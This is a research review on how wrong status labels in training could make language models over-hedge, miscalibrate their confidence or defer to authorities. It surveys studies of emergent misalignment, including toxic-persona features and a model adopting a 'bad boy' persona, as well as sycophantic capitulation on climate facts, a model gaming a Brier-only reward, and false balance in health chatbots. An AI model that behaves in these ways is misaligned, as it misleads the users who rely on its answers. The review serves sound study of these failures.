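If a model uses some of the same internal components for different political topics, changing its answers on one topic should also change its answers on the others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues looked for such shared components in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2025). For each of six topics (crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), they trained one left-leaning and one right-leaning version of each model. They then compared how strongly individual neurons, the units of the network, responded in the two versions.

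About 4% of the neurons differed between the versions on all six topics, and under 1% differed on a single topic only. To check that these neurons affect what the model writes, Zhang and colleagues copied the neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model while it was answering. Copying the activity of the neurons that differed on all six topics moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic moved answers mainly on that topic.

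They also froze the general neurons during training, so that only the rest of the network could change. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the typical shift on topics absent from training from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale where −1 is fully left and 1 is fully right. Freezing randomly chosen neurons gave no such reduction. Freezing the general neurons halved the shift when the training topic was crime, but hardly changed it when the topic was science. Overall, two-thirds of the shift remained, so the general neurons explain at most part of it.

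A surface rule about political questions could spread between topics through the same mechanism, because the network already groups these topics together. But the AI judge in this experiment had to classify each answer as left or right, with no option for a balanced one. The results therefore show that a stance can spread from one topic to another, but not whether a habit of giving balanced answers would too.

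### Training against what a model believes

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, come closest to testing the habit of saying what graders want. They trained models on false answers about four harmless subjects: arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To produce these answers, they had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and they used the ratings to sort the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer from the lowest level was Madrid, and one from the highest had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

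They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level of wrongness, and others on correct answers for comparison. They then asked every copy unrelated, open-ended questions and counted misaligned answers, those a judge rated as harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to human values. For copies trained on arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. In all four subjects, copies became more misaligned when trained on answers to which the original model gave a lower probability, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The copies kept most of their general ability, so general damage doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

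After training, the models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still ranked the true answer highest in multiple-choice tests. As a third measure, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe distinguished that kind of answer from the truth. What a model "believes" therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the disagreement between the measures.

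Their next experiment changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly treated as true, such as Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they produced two sets of answers asserting the same falsehood. The instructed set came from a model told to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. The immersive set came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which Remain had won and told that the account was true. They then trained models on only the questions and answers, with these instructions removed.

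Every trained model asserted its false fact, but the models differed in how much belief in the truth survived. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured this surviving belief as the probe's score for the true version minus its score for the false one. Among models trained on the instructed sets, surviving belief correlated with misaligned answers at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. A false fact about Pluto caused more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict.

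The immersive set caused less misalignment than the instructed one for 11 of the 12 facts. For most models trained on the immersive set, the probe scored the falsehood above the truth. A coherent story seems to have changed the model's belief with little effect on its behaviour elsewhere, while the instructed answers left the old belief in place and affected unrelated questions more. A developer would not have caught the problem with content filters, because the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets.

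Another possible explanation is that the trained models copied traces of insincerity in the wording of the instructed answers, which came from a model told to deceive. A classifier that only counted words could distinguish the two sets of answers. If the models did copy such traces, the conflict between belief and statement would matter less than the correlations suggest. The evidence is also limited to twelve facts and supervised training.

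If the result carries over to status labels, the two labelling errors should have different effects. Labelling a very well-known fact as contested would create the sharpest conflict, because the model ranks one answer far above the rest and training rewards it for writing as if it didn't. The conflict would be weaker in a borderline case. On a contested question, the model probably has no strong belief to contradict, so labelling the question as settled might train it to believe that one side is right. That error would be harder to detect by comparing what the model writes with what it believes, but it might affect answers to other questions less.

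### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

The spread of bad conduct from narrow training is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, and to a wider set of 48 questions 6% of the time. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of author who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

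One explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model can become reckless everywhere just by strengthening a character it can already imitate, but to be reckless only about medicine it must also learn a condition that limits the recklessness to that subject. By the same reasoning, "avoid committing yourself" would be easier to learn than "avoid committing yourself on these 50 questions".

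*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to steer a model towards the narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. No run produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They tried only a few schedules, so they may have missed a narrow solution. They also found that the bad behaviour spread unevenly, with the same model answering some questions badly and others almost normally.

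Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested the role of character directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into many features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed such answers.

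Training can bring out characters other than villains. Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Training could plausibly also bring out a timid or orthodox assistant, though they did not look for either.

They also ran the experiment closest to a faulty reward. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with an AI grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, and in another case insecure code. Training on many of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning might copy traces of bad intent from the example answers, but o3-mini learned only from its own answers and their scores. In the reasoning it wrote before answering,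 it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent this contrast, and much the same directions appeared in four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

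These results are good evidence that a change of character can cause the spread, but they come from a single model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked learning altogether instead of only preventing the spread to other subjects. And in Nadaf's own test of insecure code, the model trained on the security-course version misbehaved at least as often as the other model, whereas an account based on the author's intent predicts that it would misbehave less often.

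Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how similar each test question was to the training data, using the model's internal activity before training. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told an untrained model to act evil, they found no consistent relationship between distance and harm. Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

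Li and colleagues also tested whether one internal direction represents misalignment in general. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction they had found in that model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

This pattern favours something like a surface rule, which applies most strongly to questions that resemble the training examples, but it is also compatible with a character that such questions evoke more readily than others do. For status labels, both accounts imply that political questions close to the mislabelled ones are most at risk. Only a changed character would produce much extra hedging on distant questions, such as the speed of sound in water.

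### When spread is small or hard to predict

How far a behaviour spreads across subjects depends on the behaviour. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to show either unsafe advice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in one subject, then compared how often the behaviour appeared there and in other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a single curve across models and training settings. Sycophancy transferred almost one for one, for example from legal matters to finance and sport. Unsafe advice transferred less between subjects.

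Over-hedging is arguably more like sycophancy than like unsafe advice, because a model can over-hedge or be sycophantic on any subject. If over-hedging spreads as sycophancy does, a model that learns it on political questions would hedge almost as much on other subjects. Under the surface rule, hedging would instead drop sharply outside politics, and nobody has measured which is right.

The usual ways of limiting training would help little. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing settings such as the learning rate and the length of training reduced the spread mostly by also weakening the behaviour in the subject it was trained on. Training only the last few layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but made no difference to sycophancy. The curves predicted sycophancy better than unsafe advice in a model left out of the calculation.

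Larger models may be more vulnerable to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in models with more than 200 billion parameters but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. Size can't be the only factor, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced high rates of emergent misalignment in a model with 27 billion parameters. The experiments used different data and tests, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

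A model's earlier training also affects how errors spread. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training, applied to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training, made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that changing a model's default persona first makes the effects of later training spread more widely, even when that training concerns a different behaviour. The same labelling errors might therefore spread further if a developer trains an assistant's character before correcting its answers on particular topics.

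An incidental feature of the training data can also produce what looks like a change in the model's character. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then resisted a second round of it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be misaligned again. A study of status labels would face the same problem, because balanced answers are usually longer than direct ones and a model that seems to have grown timid may only have learned to write longer answers.

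### From false answers to wrongly balanced ones

Most of these experiments trained models on false, harmful or slanted content, but a wrongly balanced answer may contain no false sentence. For example, an answer reporting that some parents see a link between vaccines and autism, and that health agencies do not, is accurate sentence by sentence. It misleads through its emphasis and its missing conclusion. A model can write such an answer without asserting anything it ranks as improbable, so the conflict that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe may be weak or absent. They note that training a model to deflect or withhold information may work differently, but they didn't test this. An answer that says scientists are evenly divided, however, does make a false statement about the world.

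The food-safety experiment shows that spread doesn't require false answers, since accurate ones in a wellness tone were enough to reduce pushback. But that tone is strongly associated with a particular kind of writer, while an even-handed survey of opinion is already part of a chatbot's ordinary manner and may suggest no new character. Graham and colleagues also saw weaker shifts when they used the ordinary assistant style, so the effect of status labels could be much smaller than the figures in these studies.

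The training method adds to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues showed that the effects of a wrong reward can spread beyond the training questions under reinforcement learning, but their grader rewarded inaccuracy on every question. They suspect that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already tends to give. If so, wrongly rewarded balance would spread most readily in a model that already hedges often, and manufactured consensus in one that already tends to state firm conclusions.

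The share of wrong examples in real training would also be lower. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three-quarters of the code. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were wrong, before the model's answers changed. Graham and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data weakened the shifts without removing them. The model trained on left-leaning economics kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly in all ten political categories, while the model trained on right-leaning economics differed significantly in only two.

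In the earlier example of 850 settled questions, graders mislabelled 3.5% overall but 60% of those on politically charged subjects. None of these experiments shows which percentage would determine how far the errors affect answers to other questions. If the overall percentage matters most, the correct labels might keep the effect from spreading far. If the model learns separately about each subject it can recognise, there would be enough errors to teach it a rule for political questions.

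How the errors are spread across subjects may matter too. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment, possibly because a common character explains mistakes in many subjects better than four separate beliefs do. Graders who wrongly treat vaccines, evolution, climate change and nuclear power as contested might therefore make a model more timid in general than graders who make the same number of mistakes about vaccines alone.

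## Over-hedging and poorly calibrated confidence

A model trained on labels that mark settled questions as contested might add opposing views to a settled answer, soften its wording or report less confidence in it. People often call all three hedging, but training can change one without changing the others, and a test for one can miss the rest.

### Opposing views, cautious words and lower probabilities

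Suppose a user asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The answer "Health agencies have found no link, but many parents are convinced there is one" presents an opposing view but contains no hedging words. "The evidence would seem to suggest that it probably doesn't" hedges repeatedly without mentioning an opposing view. "I am 70% confident that it doesn't" gives a probability that is far too low for a settled question.

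A model should present opposing views when a question is contested, and give a low probability whenever it may well be wrong, even if nobody disagrees about the answer. For example, nobody disputes the population of a small village, but a model that has seen the figure only once should have little confidence in it. Euthanasia is contested, and even if a model knows all the arguments, there is no agreed fact about the right policy for it to be 60% sure of. Cautious words are harder to interpret than opposing views or probabilities, because "may" can express doubt, politeness or a wish to avoid complaints.

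Labelling a settled question as contested most directly rewards answers that present opposing views, because a grader who thinks the question is open will look for them. It probably rewards cautious wording too, since "the evidence is clear" would sound odd in a survey of opinions. The effect on the probabilities a model gives is harder to predict. Most chatbot answers don't include a probability for a grader to score, so the model would have to extend its caution from its wording to its probabilities. It might not, since the models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on false answers still ranked the true answer highest in multiple-choice tests.

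A model's wording can also mislead even when its probabilities are well calibrated. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", someone who sees only the text will trust the 15 wrong answers as much as the 35 right ones.

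### How wrong labels blur confidence

Now suppose a developer does ask the model for a number and scores it against a target set by the status label:

reward = −(stated confidence − target)²

Claim A is a settled fact that deserves a confidence of 1.0. Graders label it correctly 60% of the time, which sets the target at 1.0. The other 40% of the time they label it contested, which sets the target at 0.5, as if both sides were equally strong. Claim B is a contested empirical claim, and the evidence supports a confidence of 0.6. Graders label it correctly half the time, which sets the target at 0.6, and label it settled the other half, which sets the target at 1.0.

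With squared error, the confidence that earns the most on average is the average of the targets:

claim A: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

claim B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8

The model therefore does best by stating 0.8 for both claims. Stating the right confidence would lower its reward, because the average penalty rises from 0.06 at 0.8 to 0.10 at 1.0 on claim A, and from 0.04 at 0.8 to 0.08 at 0.6 on claim B. The model now matches its graders as closely as a single number can, but a user can't tell from its stated confidence which claim is an established fact and which is only slightly more likely than not.

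Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, would miss this. It groups a model's answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. If a test contains equal numbers of claims like A, which are all true, and claims like B, of which 60% are true, then 80% of the claims are true. The model's confidence was 80% for both kinds, so its calibration error is zero.

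Two other measures would reveal the problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. It would be 0.16 for this model and 0.12 for one that stated confidences of 1.0 and 0.6.

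Even a low error rate shifts the confidence level that maximizes reward, because there is no threshold like the one between direct and balanced answers. If graders mislabel claim A 5% of the time, that level falls to 0.975.

A developer could score the absolute distance from the target instead of its square. The model would then earn the most reward by stating the median target instead of the mean, and for claim A the median stays at 1.0 as long as most labels are right. The serious drawback is that when the target is whether a claim turned out to be true, this score rewards the model for stating complete certainty about anything more likely than not, including claim B.

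The model's confidence would also be misleading if graders mislabelled settled facts only on political subjects. Its reported confidence would then be 0.8 that vaccines don't cause autism and 1.0 that sound travels faster in water than in air. A user who compared the two could reasonably conclude that the evidence on vaccines was weaker.

### Rewards that train confidence

Researchers have tested how rewards affect calibration, mostly on questions with an answer key. The usual reward for training models to reason is binary, paying 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wild guess then costs nothing, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this with a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence, q:

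right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when its stated probability q equals p, where the reward averages p². Since p² grows with p, the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. Statisticians call the squared-error part a proper scoring rule because its average score is best when the stated probability is the true one.

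Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and science.

| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
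|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, probably because the model's accuracy rose while its confidence stayed the same. It made calibration worse on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the Brier score to the reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

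This success depended on an answer key. If status labels set the target instead, the same squared error trains the model to reproduce its graders' mistakes, as it did with claims A and B. Labels that wrongly mark a question as settled would probably do more harm than a binary reward, because they lower the score for expressing doubt, while a binary reward is unaffected by it.

Some rewards make a model lean towards too much or too little confidence even when the answer key is perfect. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, designed a range of them. Their formulas give the reward lost by a model that is right 70% of the time but states 50% or 90%:

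| Reward scheme | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Binary reward plus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.047 | 0.130 |

Under the hybrid, overstating confidence by 20 points is penalised almost three times as heavily as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA questions and mathematics problems, and found that each scheme tended to shift the models' confidence in the direction it favoured, relative to the other schemes. A model trained with an "underconfident" reward may therefore still be overconfident.

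All these schemes reward the true probability most, so a model that learned perfectly would show no lean. Presumably the lean appears because real training is imperfect and the model errs on the side where mistakes are penalized less. Wrong status labels are worse because they change which confidence level is rewarded most. More training would reduce the lean, but with wrong labels it would bring the model closer to the wrong confidence level.

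Tan and colleagues also found that a badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state a confidence near zero and receive almost no penalty. They observed models doing this selectively on ordinary datasets. Over-hedging may let a model avoid penalties in a similar way, because a vague claim is more likely to be right than a precise one.

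The one direct test of whether rewarding agreement with users also damages calibration found little effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. The model could earn up to 0.5 more by using words that sounded certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38).

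Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. The training was short and had to overcome the model's existing behaviour. Before it began, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, whereas the training rewarded confident wording. The training could have changed how certain the model sounded without changing those probabilities much, and this test would not have detected that.

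After a standard mathematical correction to the models' probabilities, the sycophantic model's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a model trained on correct trivia answers and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo sees the sycophantic model's remaining error as a sign of lasting damage, but that is hard to argue because the original model's error was higher.

### Graders who mark down uncertainty

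Wrongly labelling settled questions as contested pushes a model towards caution, but graders may prefer answers that sound certain. DeVilling argues that human graders penalise answers that admit uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate. The paper is a philosophical argument based on earlier research, with no new experiment, so it doesn't measure how strong this preference is or whether it varies by subject.

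Tests with an answer key can create the same pressure even when no human preferences are involved. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, that would remove this pressure. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence below which the model should decline. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Most tests deduct nothing for wrong answers, which is equivalent to setting t to zero, so even a poor guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

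A general preference for confidence among graders offsets some of the harm from false-contested labels but adds to the harm from false-settled ones. In the example of claims A and B, suppose graders also add a bonus of 0.2 times the stated confidence. The confidence that earns the most reward then rises by 0.1, to 0.9 for both claims. This is closer to the right value for claim A but further from the right value for claim B, and the two claims still can't be told apart by their stated confidence.

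In ordinary prose, a model can satisfy both kinds of grader by presenting opposing views in a confident voice. "There are strong arguments on both sides of the vaccine debate" contains no cautious words or admission of ignorance, but it is false balance. Counting words such as "may" and "possibly" would not detect this kind of over-hedging.

### Health chatbots and false balance

An audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 found both false balance and a confident tone in chatbots' answers to health questions. In February 2025, they put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. Experts rated the 250 answers for accuracy and completeness, paying particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers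 to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

HealthDay (2026) reports that the raters judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots were consistently confident, gave few caveats, and refused to answer only twice. When asked for treatments better than chemotherapy, they often gave a brief warning and then listed unproven ones such as herbal medicine and acupuncture, according to Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice*. Tiller and colleagues called this false balance.

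The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Mislabelling by graders is a poor explanation for this pattern, because if graders mislabelled questions mainly on controversial subjects, vaccines should have been among the worst. Missing or unreliable knowledge fits better, since there is often little good evidence about diets and supplements, and the internet is full of confident advice about them. Developers may also have worked harder on vaccines because mistakes there attract attention, in which case the result is weak evidence of how graders treat less prominent subjects.

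Some of the false balance probably came from the questions. Tiller and colleagues wrote them to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and a request for something better than chemotherapy assumes that one exists. A chatbot that accepts that assumption is agreeing with the user, whatever it learned about contested questions. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and a chatbot asked for several options may include weak ones to fill the list. BMJ Group notes that these adversarial questions may have made bad answers seem more common than they are in ordinary use.

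The models are also almost two years old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers newer models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only on a single wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, and the raters considered none of the advice potentially harmful. There is far less misinformation about wrist injuries than about cancer cures, though, so the lower figure doesn't prove that chatbots have become less prone to false balance.

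### Climate facts under pressure

Climate change is a better subject for testing whether models treat settled questions as contested, because the main facts are settled while much of the public debate is not. UNESCO and University College London presented their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate summit on 16 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Their researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages.

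When asked neutrally, the models answered about 90% of straightforward climate questions correctly. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 15 models about common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, and then disputed their correct answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and all 15 models eventually endorsed some false claims, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*.

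According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first objection, which could be as mild as "I don't think that's right". Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* gives the figure as the share of all mild objections that changed an answer. That can't be right, since accuracy would then have dropped by far more than 35 points.

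The models' tendency to agree with users explains these results better than status labels do. A model that had learned to treat climate science as contested should have given balanced answers from the start, but these models usually answered correctly at first. When they changed their answers, they endorsed the user's false claim, whereas a model that had learned false balance would be more likely to say that scientists disagree. The researchers also introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics. This alone did not affect accuracy, though it should have if the models took a sceptic's presence as a sign that a question was open.

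Status labels could still have contributed. If graders tend to call a question contested whenever people argue about it, a model might learn to treat an objection as evidence that the question is open, and become easier to talk out of its answer. It would help to test whether models give way more often on settled questions that are politically charged than on equally well-known ones that are not. If they gave way just as often on the boiling point of water, the labels would not be needed to explain it. Not all models give way, and some state the consensus more firmly to a sceptical user.

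One part of the study, which is closer to the example of claims A and B, tested how well models judge climate scientists' confidence in various findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Leading models got about 78% right and the smallest open models 47%. On the other knowledge tests, leading and large open models scored about 90%. So even models that know the science well are less reliable at judging how certain it is.

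Missing knowledge probably explains much of this, since the smallest models did worst and there is no obvious reason labelling errors would affect them more. The kinds of mistakes the models make would be more informative than their scores. Wrong labels should lead models to rate the best-supported findings too low and less certain ones too high, whereas a model that simply lacks the information would make less systematic mistakes.

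The study's other weak results have little to do with status labels. The models scored 33.8% on how two climate policies would work together, when guessing would give 33.3%, which is a failure to reason about a complicated system. Accuracy also fell from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili, most likely because the models had learned from little Swahili text.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted how often five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, used cautious words, which the health and climate studies did not do. They asked the models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

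With the detail missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Their wording barely reflected this added risk. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones.

Across both forms, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges therefore carried some information, but the wording predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56.

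Missing knowledge explains many of the wrong answers, including those to the incomplete questions, from which Sadi and colleagues had removed necessary information. It doesn't explain why the models gave no warning. Rewards for guessing and graders' preference for answers that sound sure are both plausible reasons. False-contested labels would have led to more hedging, so they can't explain its absence. False-settled labels might have encouraged a firm tone generally, but the results give no particular reason to suspect them, because these questions had answer keys and were mostly about ordinary facts.

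The way Sadi and colleagues set up and scored the test may have made hedges look rarer than they are in normal use. They told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which leaves little room for qualifications. The two raters agreed only moderately on tone at first, but agreed completely after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Answers without a hedge were usually plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

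These models hedged too little when they were wrong, but labels that wrongly mark settled questions as contested could still make their hedges less useful. If training on such labels led the models to hedge another 14 of every 100 right answers, they would hedge right and wrong answers equally often, and users could no longer use hedges to judge whether an answer was likely to be right.

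## Deference to institutions and dismissal of dissent

Labelling errors may also teach a model to follow a source's status instead of the evidence. If graders call a question settled whenever a health agency or scientific academy has announced an answer, the simplest feature that predicts their scores is who gave the answer.

### How status can replace evidence

Suppose a training set contains 100 questions that an official body has answered. The evidence strongly supports its answers to 90 of them and leaves the other ten open. A grader who relies on official announcements labels all 100 settled. A policy that always repeats the official answer earns 100 points, while one that judges the evidence correctly gives balanced answers to the ten open questions and earns 90. With correct labels, the first policy would earn 90 points and the second 100.

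A model can learn to repeat the official position even when every label is correct, because it makes mistakes when it weighs evidence. If it gets only 80 of the 100 questions right by weighing evidence, and the official position is right on 90, repeating that position earns 10 more points. Correct labels would remove this advantage once the model could judge more than 90 of the questions correctly, but labels copied from announcements would preserve it however accurate the model became.

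### When deference is justified

Following experts is often the best use of the evidence a person has. Suppose a question has two possible answers. An expert body picks the right one 90% of the time, and a non-specialist who reads the studies on their own picks it 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the experts are right and the reader is wrong 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse happens 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6). When the two disagree, the experts are right about 86% of the time (0.36/0.42).

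A non-specialist who follows expert consensus is therefore usually right, and would do worse by overruling it. The same is true of a model that assesses evidence no better than a non-specialist. But 86% still leaves room for error, and the figure depends on how reliable the experts are on that question. They may be speaking outside their field or before good data exist, and an agency may have aims other than accuracy, such as preventing a run on scarce supplies. Ten agencies that all copied one report provide little more evidence than the report itself.

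Someone who defers for good reasons becomes less confident when these things apply. A model that has learned only to recognise an official name would be equally confident every time. The two behave alike on most questions and differ mainly where the official position is stronger than the evidence supports or has not caught up with newer evidence.

### The airborne spread of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which fall to the ground quickly. The evidence on both sides was limited. Most known infections were among close contacts, which was consistent with droplet spread. But a laboratory study published on 17 March had found that the virus could survive for three hours in a fine mist, and research on the related SARS virus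 had suggested that it spread through the air in a Hong Kong housing estate.

The next day, newspapers reported a more worrying case, a choir rehearsal held on 10 March in Skagit County, Washington. One of the 61 people who attended had cold symptoms. County health officials later counted 52 more confirmed or probable cases, and published their investigation in May. On 6 July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health agencies to recognise that the virus spread through the air. Three days later the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. By then the dispute was partly about words, because many doctors reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles that spread easily over long distances.

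Over the following months, researchers collected infectious virus from hospital air more than two metres from patients, and studies of further outbreaks also suggested that the virus spread through the air. On 30 April 2021 the WHO changed its public guidance to say that the virus could spread more than one metre through the air in such rooms.

Suppose a grader had given answers to "Is COVID-19 airborne?" 1 point if they matched the WHO's position that day and 0 otherwise.

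| WHO position used for the label | "No, it isn't" | "It may be, but scientists disagree" | "Yes, it can be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020: not airborne | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 July 2020: cannot be ruled out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 April 2021: can spread through the air in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The balanced answer gets no reward in March 2020, full reward in July and no reward again in April 2021. A grader who followed the evidence would have agreed with the last two labels. The first label wrongly marked a contested question as settled, and would have taught a model to deny something that the WHO itself accepted as possible 15 weeks later.

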